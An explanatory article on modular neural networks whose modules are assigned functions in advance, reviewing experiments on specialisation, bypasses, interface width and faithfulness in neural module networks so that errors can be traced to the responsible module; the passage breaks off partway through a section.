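# Neural networks built from modules with assigned functions, as a way to trace outputs to the computations behind them

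## What a designated module is and what it should make traceable

A modular neural network consists of distinguishable parts, each of which does a piece of the overall task. In some of these networks, the division of labour arises during training, and researchers have to work out afterwards which part does what. In others, a designer decides at the outset that, for example, one part will read documents and another will do arithmetic, then builds or trains the network so that the parts take on those jobs. A part whose function the designer chose before or during training is a designated module. It can be a group of neurons, a larger block inside a network, or a complete network. The main reason to designate modules is traceability. When the network gives an answer, a person should be able to find the computation that produced it by looking at what each module passed on.

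### How a neural network computes

A neural network is made of units called neurons, arranged in layers, that each do simple arithmetic. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies one more small step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting number is called its activation. Each layer after the first works on the activations from the layer before it. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations vary with the network's input.

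Training sets the network's weights. The training program compares the network's answer on an example with the correct answer and computes a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this for a huge number of examples. The procedure doesn't specify what any particular neuron is for. If two jobs end up mixed together in the same hundred neurons and the answers are right, the gradient does not favor separating them.

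Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it, so later layers can generally still read what an early layer wrote. A dense network uses all its weights to process every token. A mixture of experts has layers with several sub-networks side by side, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The name "expert" can mislead. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers typically tune these routers to spread the load evenly, without considering what each expert means to a human reader.

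### Why functions are hard to locate

An ordinary network typically represents a feature of its input, such as the mention of a city, as a pattern across many neurons, which researchers call a distributed representation. A single neuron is also often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features with no obvious connection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

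A common explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. In the simplest case, a city name pushes one neuron to +1 and a date pushes it to −1. A later layer can recover the city by keeping only positive values and the date by keeping only negative ones. This loses little information as long as cities and dates rarely appear together. When they do, the two values cancel to 0 and the network loses both features.

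Switching this neuron off removes the date, so it passes the obvious test for handling dates, but the city disappears too. Real networks are harder to interpret because many more features share neurons and each feature lies along a combination of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes such a network as a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron would stand for a single concept. Most of the theory comes from small artificial models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the source of much of it, presents superposition itself as likely to carry over to real networks, but the finer geometry as much less certain to do so.

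Faults are hard to trace in an ordinary neural network. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the tight coupling between neurons makes it infeasible "even in theory" to separate the network's functions. That is probably too strong, since researchers have isolated some mechanisms in trained networks, but the difficulty explains why one might prefer to assign functions to modules before training.

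### Wiring, function and who chose it

The word "modular" covers at least two different properties. Structural modularity means that a network has many connections inside each part and few between parts, while functional specialisation means that different parts are needed for different tasks. Amer and Maul call the first property topological modularity, and hold that it is necessary but not sufficient for functional modularity. It is necessary because their definition requires a function to belong to a topological module. Their claim that it is not sufficient is empirical, and an experiment has tested it.

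Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two sub-networks of 100 neurons and gave each one its own handwritten digit. The whole network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if they differed. Each half therefore needed only a single bit from its neighbour, odd or even, and a clean division of labour was there for the taking. The experimenters varied the cross-connections from one in each direction up to all 10,000, and scored the wiring with a standard measure, Q, which compares the share of connections inside the parts with the share that random wiring would give. For this network

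Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p),

where p is the fraction of possible cross-connections that exist. Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and reaches 0.5 when the halves have no connection at all.

At Q = 0.35, where the wiring looks fairly modular but about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections remain, the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible cross-connections. This is a toy network on a toy task, so the thresholds shouldn't be carried over to anything larger. The more general lesson is that a diagram with separate boxes is no evidence that the boxes do separate things. In the later journal version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) also found that specialisation varies over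 time as information flows through the network, which makes it hard to give each part one permanent label.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes architectural modularity, where designers explicitly build in distinct modules with different goals, from emergent modularity, which develops during training. Designated modules, whose functions are chosen by a designer, do not quite match the architectural category. An ordinary mixture of experts has separate experts by construction, but nobody assigns them subjects, so any specialisation among them is emergent. The paper also lists mixtures of experts as a way to encourage emergent modularity. A designer can, however, reserve some neurons in an ordinary layer for one function by controlling which data may update them. Those neurons form a designated module even though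 the wiring does not separate them from the rest of the layer.

### Two analogies

Software engineers already have something like traceability. A program consists of routines with defined inputs and outputs, and when the result is wrong, a programmer can print the intermediate values and look for the first incorrect one. Amer and Maul argue that errors in modular networks are similarly easier to localise and fix if the modules correspond to functions. But in a well-written program, a routine that adds numbers can't read the invoice they came from unless a programmer passes it in, whereas a trained network will use any path that lowers the error, even if its designer intended the modules to work differently.

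The brain is the other usual comparison. Mahowald and colleagues review the evidence that language occupies its own network of brain regions. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and draw on their knowledge of the world. People with semantic dementia can still speak but lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures. Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which each ability can fail while the other survives, a double dissociation. It is good evidence that separate functions and general intelligence can coexist. It doesn't show that every function has its own region, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some brain regions seem to be inherently multi-functional.

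### Three conditions, and an invoice

For a designated module to make outputs traceable, the following has to hold:

1. The module performs its assigned function, and no other part performs it.
2. A person can read the module's intermediate output, the values that it passes on before the final answer exists.
3. Later parts use that output, and do not get the same information by a bypass, a path around the module.

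Suppose a system totals invoices using a reader module that extracts the amounts and an adder module that sums them. Given an invoice that lists 20 and 50, the system outputs 80. An engineer checks the reader's output and finds 30 and 50. Those sum to 80, so the adder worked correctly and the error is in the reader. The same check also catches errors that cancel. If the adder had also made an error and output 70, the total would have been correct, but the 30 would still have shown that the reader was wrong.

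This works only because all the conditions hold. Suppose the first one fails because the reader also does some of the adding. This can happen if the designer trains both modules together and scores only the total, since passing on 0 and 70 then scores the same as passing on 20 and 50. On the faulty invoice, the reader now outputs 0 and 80. The engineer can still trace the fault to the reader, but can't tell whether it misread the 20 as 30 or read both amounts correctly and added them wrongly. Collecting more samples of bad handwriting, the natural repair for a reading error, might not help.

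The same condition can also fail in the adder, if the adder does part of the reading. Suppose the reader often mistakes 20 for 30, and the adder has learned in training to subtract 10 whenever it receives a 30. The invoice total is still correct, at 70. But after the engineer notices the false 30 and repairs the reader, every invoice with a genuine 30 comes out 10 short.

Now suppose the reader passes on 200 activations, which the engineer can't interpret directly, instead of two plain numbers. The engineer trains a probe, a small separate model that translates activations into amounts, and it outputs 30 and 50. But the activations encode 20 and 50 in a form the adder can use, and the adder added them incorrectly. Because of the probe's mistake, the engineer blames the reader instead of the adder. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for interpreting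 the insides of networks, notes that a probe can also fail to find information that is present, and that a successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe found.

That last problem gets worse if the adder can bypass the reader. The adder might have a second connection, directly to the image of the invoice, and its weights on the reader's output might shrink to almost nothing during training. On this invoice, the adder extracts 20 and 60 from the image and outputs 80. The reader outputs 30 and 50, which also add up to 80 by coincidence. The engineer repairs the reader so that it correctly outputs 20 and 50, but the system still answers 80. Inspecting the reader's output could not have revealed that the adder barely uses it, but changing that output would have. If the adder depended on the reader, replacing the reader's output with 20 and 50 would change the answer to 70.

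Gao and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of intrinsic interpretability, meaning transparency that is part of the model's own computation. The interpretable components must lie on the critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. They allow hybrid designs with side channels, which give up some of this fidelity for better performance. Unlabeled information can also pass through the intended channel. If the reader can output decimals, 30.02 could carry a hint about the supplier that isn't in any label. This is called leakage. A bypass is probably the worst of these failures for someone judging a finished system, since every displayed value looks plausible and the arithmetic is correct.

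Even when tracing works, it identifies the module responsible but doesn't explain the computation inside it. The engineer knows that the reader turned 20 into 30, but not why. Amer and Maul concede that distributed representations persist inside each module, and claim only that loose coupling between modules makes it realistic to localise a fault. That may be enough for the invoice, but if the reader is itself a large network, most of the computation behind the error remains unexplained.

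### Why safety researchers want this

Good test scores reveal little about how a network reaches its answers. Räuker and colleagues note that test sets can miss harmful biases or deceptive solutions, and can even reward them. Their reasons for studying a network's internals include fixing bugs and determining responsibility after a failure. Some tools explain a network after training, but Gao and colleagues describe a gap between such explanations and the model's true computation. Designated modules are meant to narrow that gap by making the explanation part of the computation.

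Two papers make a fairly direct safety case for modular models. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience in safety work, proposes models with explicit modules for functions such as perception, memory and decision-making, joined by clear interfaces. Researchers could then verify each module independently, follow the flow of information between modules, and place monitors and safety constraints at the interfaces. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes separate modules for vision, sound and language, modelled on the cortex. Luthra expects that engineers could inspect and debug each module's output independently.

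Both works argue for building such systems, but neither shows anyone finding a real fault this way. The passage in the roadmap proposes a programming language for cognitive models. Luthra ran a small experiment, but it measured whether grouping features inside a language model by subject made them more stable, not whether it made errors easier to trace. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says that constraints such as modularity may offer a more practical route to auditable systems if they improve transparency without substantially harming capability.

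Designated modules might also let designers remove a dangerous ability. If they knew which module held it, they could set that module's weights to zero and retrain the rest of the network to recover any useful performance lost with it. This would work only if no other part of the network had learned the same ability and the retraining did not bring it back.

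## Choosing the functions and the connections between modules

Before training starts, the designer of a modular network has to decide which functions to list, what kind of part will perform each one, what the parts may pass to each other, and which other routes between them to cut. Making the decisions in that order makes sense because each one limits the next. For example, an adder that needs only amounts can have a much narrower interface than a module that needs the whole input.

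### Which functions to list

Each function should have an output that a person can check. For example, "extract the amounts" is a better choice than "understand the invoice", because the first has a correct answer for every invoice, so an engineer can mark the module's output right or wrong, while the second doesn't define a correct output to test against.

The training data also has to include examples on which the functions give different outputs. If every invoice in the training set lists a single item, the amount and the total are always the same number, so reading the amount and adding up the amounts always give the same answer. Béna and Goodman tested a version of this in their two-digit task by changing how often the two digits matched. Specialisation disappeared when the digits often matched, since each digit then carried a lot of information about the other. Specialisation was stronger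 when the two inputs were letters from separate sets.

A designer who lacks a good list of functions can get suggestions from a trained network. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes training a generalist and then using its confusion matrix, a table of which classes it mistakes for which, to decide what each specialist should train on. *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* (2023) instead groups images by the similarity of their representations in an existing network, and assigns each group to one expert. One expert received almost all the dog breeds, so it could be labelled "dog breeds". Another received a mixture, mostly of household objects, and most classes were spread over several experts. Such a grouping is a reasonable first draft of a function list, but someone still has to remove the groups that have no clear label.

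### Neurons, experts or whole networks

The smallest practical module is a group of neurons inside an ordinary layer. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) argue in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* that explaining a large network neuron by neuron is hopeless because it has so many neurons and few mean anything alone. Reserving a group leaves the rest of the architecture unchanged, so it is easy to add to an existing model. The drawback is that every neuron in the next layer can receive the group's activations along with everything else in the layer.

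Experts have clearer borders. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, write the output of the original design as

ŷ = p₁o₁ + p₂o₂ + … + p_M o_M,

where oᵢ is the output of expert i and pᵢ is the weight that the router (which they call a gate) gives it. If p₁ is 0.98, the answer came almost entirely from expert 1, and anyone can read that off. *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, a workshop paper, describes the attraction well: an engineer could attribute an error either to the router, for choosing the wrong expert, or to the expert itself. The same paper finds that the usual training methods don't guarantee a division of labour that makes this possible.

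In a transformer, each layer can have its own experts and its own router. A model with 30 layers and 4 experts in each has 120 experts. A "mathematics expert" is then 30 sub-networks that share a name, one in each layer, and the designer has to decide whether the name should mean the same thing in every layer.

The depth of a split matters even when only one layer is divided. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided one layer of an image classifier into four modules and kept only one active for each image. Dividing the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy from 58.80 to 57.16 per cent, while dividing the third raised it from 58.80 to 59.12. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small gain may be noise. They argue, plausibly, that the early split lowered accuracy because early features are still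 useful for every class and the split takes them away from most of the network.

Making each module a whole network and connecting them in a pipeline gives the designer the most control. Each network can have its own architecture and training data, and the networks interact only through the connections the designer builds. However, someone has to train and run several networks, and no network is assigned to a function the designer left off the list. This is probably the best choice for traceability alone. The reasons to choose smaller modules are cost and performance.

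### What the interface may carry

Suppose a module receives a picture of 10 objects and outputs a yes or no for each one to indicate whether it is red. This message takes 10 bits, so there are only 1,024 possible messages, and a person can read every one.

Suppose the module instead passes on a vector of 768 numbers, as a small transformer might. At 16 bits per number, the vector can carry 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits, and the answer about red objects needs 10 of them. The other 12,278 could hold about 1,500 characters of plain text, enough for the shape and position of every object and a guess at the final answer. The label "reports which objects are red" would still be true, but it would describe less than a thousandth of what the interface can carry.

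This is an upper limit, and a trained network won't use all of it. But even a tiny leak can be harmful. In the two-digit task, each half needed only one bit from the other.

Béna and Goodman ran into the problem of width when they tried to measure specialisation. To test whether a sub-network had learned to recognise its digit, they retrained only the final readout on that task. The readout did very well even when the sub-network's recurrent weights were random, because the 100 activations still contained enough of the original image for the readout to recognise the digit itself. They then inserted a layer of 5 neurons before the readout, enough to represent which digit it is but not much else about the image.

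In the later study, Béna and Goodman found that this narrow layer also made the modules specialise more. They suggest that it limits how much of the computation the output layer can do, so the modules have to do more of it. An interface can therefore change what the modules learn, as well as what an engineer can see. If a downstream module has too much capacity and receives too much information, it may do the computation meant for earlier modules.

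The number of neurons in an interface is only a rough measure of how many bits it can pass, since one connection can carry a finely graded number. Rounding each value to yes or no limits it to one bit, but makes the interface harder to train. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and designers need a workaround.

A narrow interface also discards any information its designer forgot to include. If the reader can pass on only numbers and some invoices are in dollars, the adder will add dollars to euros. In the two-digit task, accuracy rose as the experimenters allowed more connections between the halves. The designer should therefore list what the next module needs and make the interface just wide enough to carry it. If accuracy then drops, the designer should first check whether the list is missing an item. Adding that item by name is better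 than widening the interface by a few hundred unlabelled numbers.

### Which bypasses to close

The most important bypass is usually direct access to the input, because an adder that receives the invoice can also read it. Béna and Goodman compared networks in which each half received only its own digit with networks in which both halves received both, and found much less specialisation in the second case. With shared inputs, specialisation depended mainly on module size and appeared once a module was too small to recognise both digits. If a designer can't remove a bypass, making the modules smaller may help.

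The way a network produces its output can also reduce specialisation. In some of the networks, each half produced its own answer and the network used the more confident one. Often the same half supplied every answer, so it needed information about both digits. The halves specialised more when both fed a shared readout.

The timing of communication also affects specialisation. These networks ran for several steps, and specialisation dropped when densely connected halves first exchanged signals. If the inputs were noisy, it kept falling with further exchanges. Modules that work alone and communicate only once, late in the run, should stay specialised for longer.

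A transformer's residual stream is a large bypass around any designated module, because later layers can read the stream regardless of what the module outputs. Closing the bypass requires removing information from the stream, which is likely to hurt performance. Designers who place modules inside a transformer mostly leave the bypass open, so they have to measure how much the answer depends on the module.

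### Why separate parts don't divide the work by themselves

Experiments give little reason to expect that training on the final answer alone will give each module its own function, even with suitable modules and narrow connections between them.

On two of the three measures, the two-digit networks specialised only when almost no cross-connections remained, but on the third, the score rose substantially once fewer than about 11 per cent of the possible cross-connections remained. For this third measure, Béna and Goodman searched for the 5 per cent of weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many lay in each half. In the later study, with only 25 neurons in each half, specialisation was still weak at Q values above 0.4, which corresponds to fewer than about 70 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. They advise using other methods to induce specialisation rather than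 relying on sparse wiring.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, ran a much larger test, with about 20,000 models. They generated artificial data from a known set of rules, between 2 and 32 of them. In the simplest version, each example consisted of two inputs and a rule label, and the label determined how to combine the inputs:

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where c is the rule and α and β are its two coefficients. Every modular network had exactly as many modules as there were rules, so a perfect division was available: one module per rule. The experimenters compared four designs:

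- one undivided network;
- a modular network that chose its modules from the inputs and the rule label together;
- a modular network that chose its modules from the rule label alone;
- a modular network in which the experimenters assigned one module to each rule.

They measured two kinds of failure. Collapse means that some modules go almost unused. For R modules, one of their collapse scores is 1 − R × (the share of the least used module). If the least used of four modules handles 5 per cent of the work, the score is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. Poor specialisation means that several modules contribute to the same rule. The two can occur separately. For example, a network that picks its modules at random does not specialise, even though it avoids collapse by using them all equally.

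The networks that had to find their own division had both problems, which worsened as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules from the rule label alone helped only slightly. This is the most telling result, because training missed a division as simple as sending rule 1 to module 1 and rule 2 to module 2. Each module also received the rule label as an input, so a single module could learn several rules, and training on the error in the final answer probably did little to separate them again.

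The networks with assigned modules had the best results most often. The ordinary modular networks beat the undivided ones by only a small margin, and when there were few rules, the undivided networks were about as good or sometimes better. Mittal and colleagues used unlimited synthetic data and didn't tune the training settings for each model, so a careful engineer might get better divisions than they did. But good divisions are harder to find for real tasks, which don't come with a rule label.

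Krishnamurthy and colleagues found similar failures with real images. They trained a mixture of five experts on 10,000 handwritten digits, hoping each expert would handle about two digits, but the router used only three experts. They then trained six experts on a mix of six clothing classes and six digits. One expert still received both clothing and digits, even though the two look very different.

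The experimenters tested whether these odd divisions were efficient in some way that people don't see. They trained five experts on fixed pairs of digits (0 with 7, 1 with 9, and so on), froze them, and trained a router to choose among them. The router learned the pairs easily. They then froze that router and trained new experts with it, and did the same with a router that had found its own division. Over five runs, the average test error was 8 per cent with the assigned pairs and 12 per cent with the self-found division. On the mixed clothing and digits, the corresponding errors were 10 and 15 per cent.

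So better divisions existed and the router could represent them, but joint training failed to find them. However, the pairs, such as 0 and 7, were arbitrary and not natural categories. The experiment supports an even division with clear boundaries, but it provides little evidence about whether a division that makes sense to people also improves accuracy.

Joint training fails partly because the experts and the router keep changing together. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* notes that each expert's training set changes with what all the other experts are doing. Small early differences can then grow. Rossigneux and Haroun explain that a module that responds slightly more strongly at the start receives more training examples, which makes it respond more strongly still. In the extreme case, every example goes to one module, and a layer with k equal modules keeps only about 1/k of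 its capacity.

### Training pressures that separate parts without naming them

The standard remedy for collapse is to add a penalty for uneven use, which does get the modules used. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested a mixture of 20 experts on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Without a penalty, the images were spread as unevenly as if only about two experts had shared them equally. A standard balancing penalty raised that number to about 16, but the error also rose, from 46.0 to 48.3 per cent. Such a penalty depends only on how often the router picks each expert. Their alternative, which sends similar images to the same expert, had a slightly lower error than the mixture with no penalty (45.7 per cent), but it used the equivalent of only two or three experts.

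Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, put the pressure on the wiring. They divide the neurons on both sides of a layer's weights into clusters and define clusterability as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

If a layer has two weights of 3 inside its clusters and two weights of 1 between them, C is 18/20, or 0.9. Training minimises the usual error minus λC, where λ sets how much separation counts. Without the λC term, the best two clusters the experimenters could find in an ordinary image network had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

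With the pressure, the networks split into four nearly separate clusters, but these were no more specialised than arbitrary clusters of an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, an image set with ten classes, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but the clusters of the ordinary network also specialised by class. In a version of the small language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, neither kind of cluster specialised by topic, and the clustered model performed worse. For about 80 per cent of the samples, no cluster in a clustered GPT-2 could produce the right prediction alone.

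The one gain from clustering was smaller circuits. The experimenters automatically pruned the CIFAR-10 networks to find the circuit for each class, meaning the part of the network needed to recognise that class. The ordinary network's circuits had on average 61 per cent more parameters than the clustered network's. The connections between clusters made up less than 0.4 per cent of all parameters, so deleting them can't explain the difference. Smaller circuits leave an engineer with less to inspect, even if the clusters don't have clear functions.

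Rossigneux and Haroun put the pressure on usage instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide a layer's neurons into modules, and measure how strongly each module responds to an image.
2. Convert the responses into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Penalise the network if the probabilities for a single image are spread out, and also if their average over many images is uneven.
4. Keep only the strongest module active and set the others to zero.

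With four modules, one module should ideally have a probability near 1 on each image, and each module's probability should average 0.25 across images. The error on the final answer uses the class labels, but the penalty does not. In that layer, the error updates only the module that stayed active.

On a 100-class set of photographs, the modular network's accuracy was 57.84 per cent, against 58.77 for the ordinary network. Its active module gave far more information about the image's class. The information score, which has a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules, was 0.649 for the modular network, 0.036 for the ordinary network and 0.049 for one trained with the clusterability loss. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

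The study's control experiment is its most useful part for traceability. The experimenters trained a network with the same penalties but left all the modules active. The modules still came to respond to different classes, so they looked like specialists, but accuracy fell badly when only the strongest module stayed on at test time. The modules had come to depend on each other because training had never required any of them to work alone. Sparsely trained modules also did worse when all of them were on at test time, with accuracy falling from 58.06 to 53.54 per cent in one run, but they did better than the densely trained modules did with only the strongest one on.

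A module that is active for dogs may need three others to recognise one. Sparse training doesn't always make modules much more specialised than parts of an ordinary network. In the second fully connected layer of a sparsely trained network, switching off a module reduced accuracy on the classes that mostly used it by 10.99 percentage points more than accuracy on the rest. In an ordinary network cut into four blocks, the same gap was 10.58 points. The difference between the networks was much clearer one layer later, where the gap was 18.15 points in the sparsely trained network and 6.77 in the ordinary one.

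### Why someone still has to find out what each part does

None of these pressures specifies what a module should do. They can reward a network for having four distinct parts, but which part does what depends on the data and the random starting weights. Rossigneux and Haroun trained separate networks with four and eight modules. Of the class pairs that shared a module in the first, 28 per cent also shared one in the second. That is twice the chance rate, and some pairs have to separate when there are more modules. But most pairs did separate, so an engineer who retrains the network can't simply reuse the old module labels.

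Soligo and colleagues show that labelling modules takes a lot of work even in a very small network. They trained agents to play simple grid games, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and a penalty that grew with the distance between connected neurons. Separate modules emerged for moving along different axes. To find them, the researchers had to modify a standard community-detection algorithm, because the usual version cut modules in the wrong places. They then had to change each module's weights and observe how the agent's behaviour changed. In a game where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, both modules kept using the key's identity, so they never separated completely.

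Labelling modules involves more guesswork in larger networks. One of the clusters in the study by Golechha and colleagues mainly recognised ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds. They suggest this is because all three have a pointed front. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the cluster responds to blue backgrounds instead. Even a correct label of this kind usually describes only which inputs a module handles, and an engineer tracing an error also needs to know what the module does with them.

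If the designer already knows a good division, Krishnamurthy and colleagues recommend training the experts on their own sub-tasks first and the router afterwards. Each expert then has a label before anyone has seen the results, so a test can show that the label is wrong. A label invented after looking at a module's behaviour will fit that behaviour, so it needs checking on new examples.

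## Building a network from one module per reasoning step

Many questions can be broken down into a series of functions. Checking whether all the dogs in a picture are black, for example, can be done by finding the dogs, picking out the black ones, counting both groups and comparing the counts. A neural module network has a module assigned to each kind of step. A parser translates the question into a short program, and the network connects its modules in the program's order, so different questions produce different arrangements of the same modules. Together, the program and the modules' outputs appear to be a complete record of how the network reached its answer.

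If the program is wrong, the trace is wrong before any module runs. The first module network used a parser with fixed grammatical rules. According to Berlot-Attwell's review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), this parser added spurious steps to the programs for roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the questions in one set about photographs. Later networks learned to parse rather than using fixed rules. Choosing a single program blocks the gradient, as rounding an interface's values does, so one of these networks first imitated an expert parser and then improved by trial and error.

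### From a sentence to True or False

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use the sentence "All the dogs are black", which becomes the program

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The innermost steps run first. Before the program starts, an object detector draws boxes around things in the picture, and a transformer turns every box and every word into a vector. If the picture shows a black dog, a brown dog and a black sofa, the modules should behave like this:

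| Step | What it receives | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` | the word "dogs" and the image features of each box | 1 for each dog and 0 for the sofa: (1, 1, 0) |
| `filter[black]` | the word "black", the image features and (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| `count`, for all dogs | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| `count`, for black dogs | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| `equal` | 2 and 1 | False |

Real outputs are less tidy. `find` and `filter` give each box a probability, and `count` passes on a probability for each possible number. `equal` then adds up the chances that the two counts agree:

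P(equal) = Σₖ P(first count = k) × P(second count = k).

If the first count is 2 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and the second is 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, the probability that the counts are equal is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the network answers False.

`equal` is a fixed formula, but `find` and `filter` have learned weights. In the basic version, training scores only the final True or False, which doesn't specify which boxes hold dogs.

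### Improving a network by looking at its masks

*Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known example of how readable modules can be useful. It used CLEVR, a large set of questions about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The first module network scored 72.1 per cent on CLEVR. A later one scored 96.9 per cent, but its modules exchanged large blocks of features that were hard to interpret. Mascharka and colleagues limited most of the connections between modules to an attention mask, which assigns each region of the image a number between 0 and 1.

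MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the team worked, illustrates the network with a question about the colour of a large metal cube. The first mask highlights the large objects, the next keeps only the metal ones, and a third keeps only the cube. The last module identifies the cube's colour as red.

The first version answered 98.7 per cent of the test questions correctly, but the researchers found two faults in its masks. Faint attention was scattered over the empty background, probably because later modules could filter it out and training therefore did not penalize it. The masks were also too coarse. On a grid of 14 × 14 regions, the network could not separate objects that stood close together, and in one case it misidentified a cylinder as a sphere. The researchers added a penalty on attention and refined the grid to 28 × 28. These changes raised accuracy to 99.1 per cent, removing nearly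 a third of the errors.

The penalty alone lowered accuracy slightly, to 98.5 per cent, so the finer grid probably accounts for the gain. An engineer might also have tried a finer grid without seeing any masks. The penalty clearly made the masks easier to read. Precision, the share of attended areas whose centre lay on an object that the module should have selected, rose from 0.41 in the first version to 0.90 with the penalty and 0.98 with both changes. Recall, the share of the correct objects that the masks covered, rose from 0.86 to 0.92 and then 0.99.

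A second experiment gives stronger evidence for the value of modules. The researchers trained the network on scenes in which cubes and cylinders never shared a colour, then swapped the colours. Accuracy fell from 98.8 to 75.4 per cent. In one scene, the module for cubes missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder, while the module for brown things found both brown objects. Over many scenes, the chance of identifying an object's shape correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.22, but for colour it fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. An engineer could therefore trace the fault to the shape modules without examining the computations inside them. Further training on 30,000 questions with the new colours raised accuracy on such questions to 96.3 per cent.

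The original scenes gave no way to tell a module for cubes from one for "cubes in the usual colours", as with the single-item invoices in the previous section.

The masks also don't cover the steps that produce the answer. The modules that determine a colour or count objects output blocks of features, which Mascharka and colleagues concede cannot easily be visualised. When the network answers a counting question, a person can see which objects it attended to but not how it counted them.

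### Right answers from the wrong steps

Subramanian and colleagues examined whether modules generally perform the steps assigned to them in the program. They introduced module-wise faithfulness, which measures how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from its label. They tested one network on NLVR2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, and another on DROP, a set of questions about passages of text. They supplied the correct program in all the faithfulness tests, so parsing errors could not lower the modules' scores.

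For the photographs, experts took 536 examples and drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The scoring works as follows:

1. A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5.
2. A selected box is correct if it overlaps sufficiently with one that the experts drew. The area the two boxes share must be more than half of the area they cover together.
3. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found.
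4. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

Even perfect modules could not score 1, because they can select only boxes that the object detector has proposed. The upper bound was 0.89.

| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` that receives image features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| `count` that only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
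| Small `count` without image features | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Small `count`, words without context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Small `count`, `find` and `filter` pre-trained on labelled boxes | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Small `count`, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The version with the flexible `count` module was almost as accurate as an ordinary transformer, which scored 71.7 per cent, but its trace was nearly worthless. The best combination of remedies raised faithfulness to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. That is worthwhile for anyone who needs the trace, though 0.47 is still only about half the highest possible score.

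The exact numbers depend a lot on the scoring. The flexible version had an average precision and an average recall of 0.39 each, but an F1 of 0.11, because Subramanian and colleagues computed F1 for each example before averaging, and a module can have high precision on some examples and high recall on others. An F1 of 0.11 therefore doesn't mean that the modules are right 11 per cent of the time. When they averaged over single uses of a module instead, the worst and best versions scored 0.39 and 0.55. When they stopped penalising boxes that overlapped slightly with a correct one, the scores were 0.25 and 0.62. The best version stayed well ahead of the worst under every method.

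Some of the shortfall also has little to do with misplaced functions. In the best version, `find` scored 0.71 on dogs but only 0.05 on safety pins, which are rare in the data. `relocate`, which moves from an object to a part of it such as a tongue, scored 0.21, lower than in the flexible version. Its targets are small, and the experts found it hard to draw boxes around them. A few of the supplied programs were also needlessly complicated, which forced modules to be used in odd ways.

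### How functions end up in the wrong module

#### A later module that can do the earlier ones' work

The flexible `count` receives a weighted sum of the boxes' image features, so it can recognise objects itself, like the adder in the first section that could read the invoice directly. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities for most boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three.

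In the dog picture, suppose `find` returns only the black dog. If `count` just adds up probabilities, it gives 1 for both groups, so `equal` wrongly returns True and training has an error to correct. If `count` also has access to the image, it can still give 2 for the first group. The final answer is then correct even though `find` is wrong, so training doesn't correct `find`.

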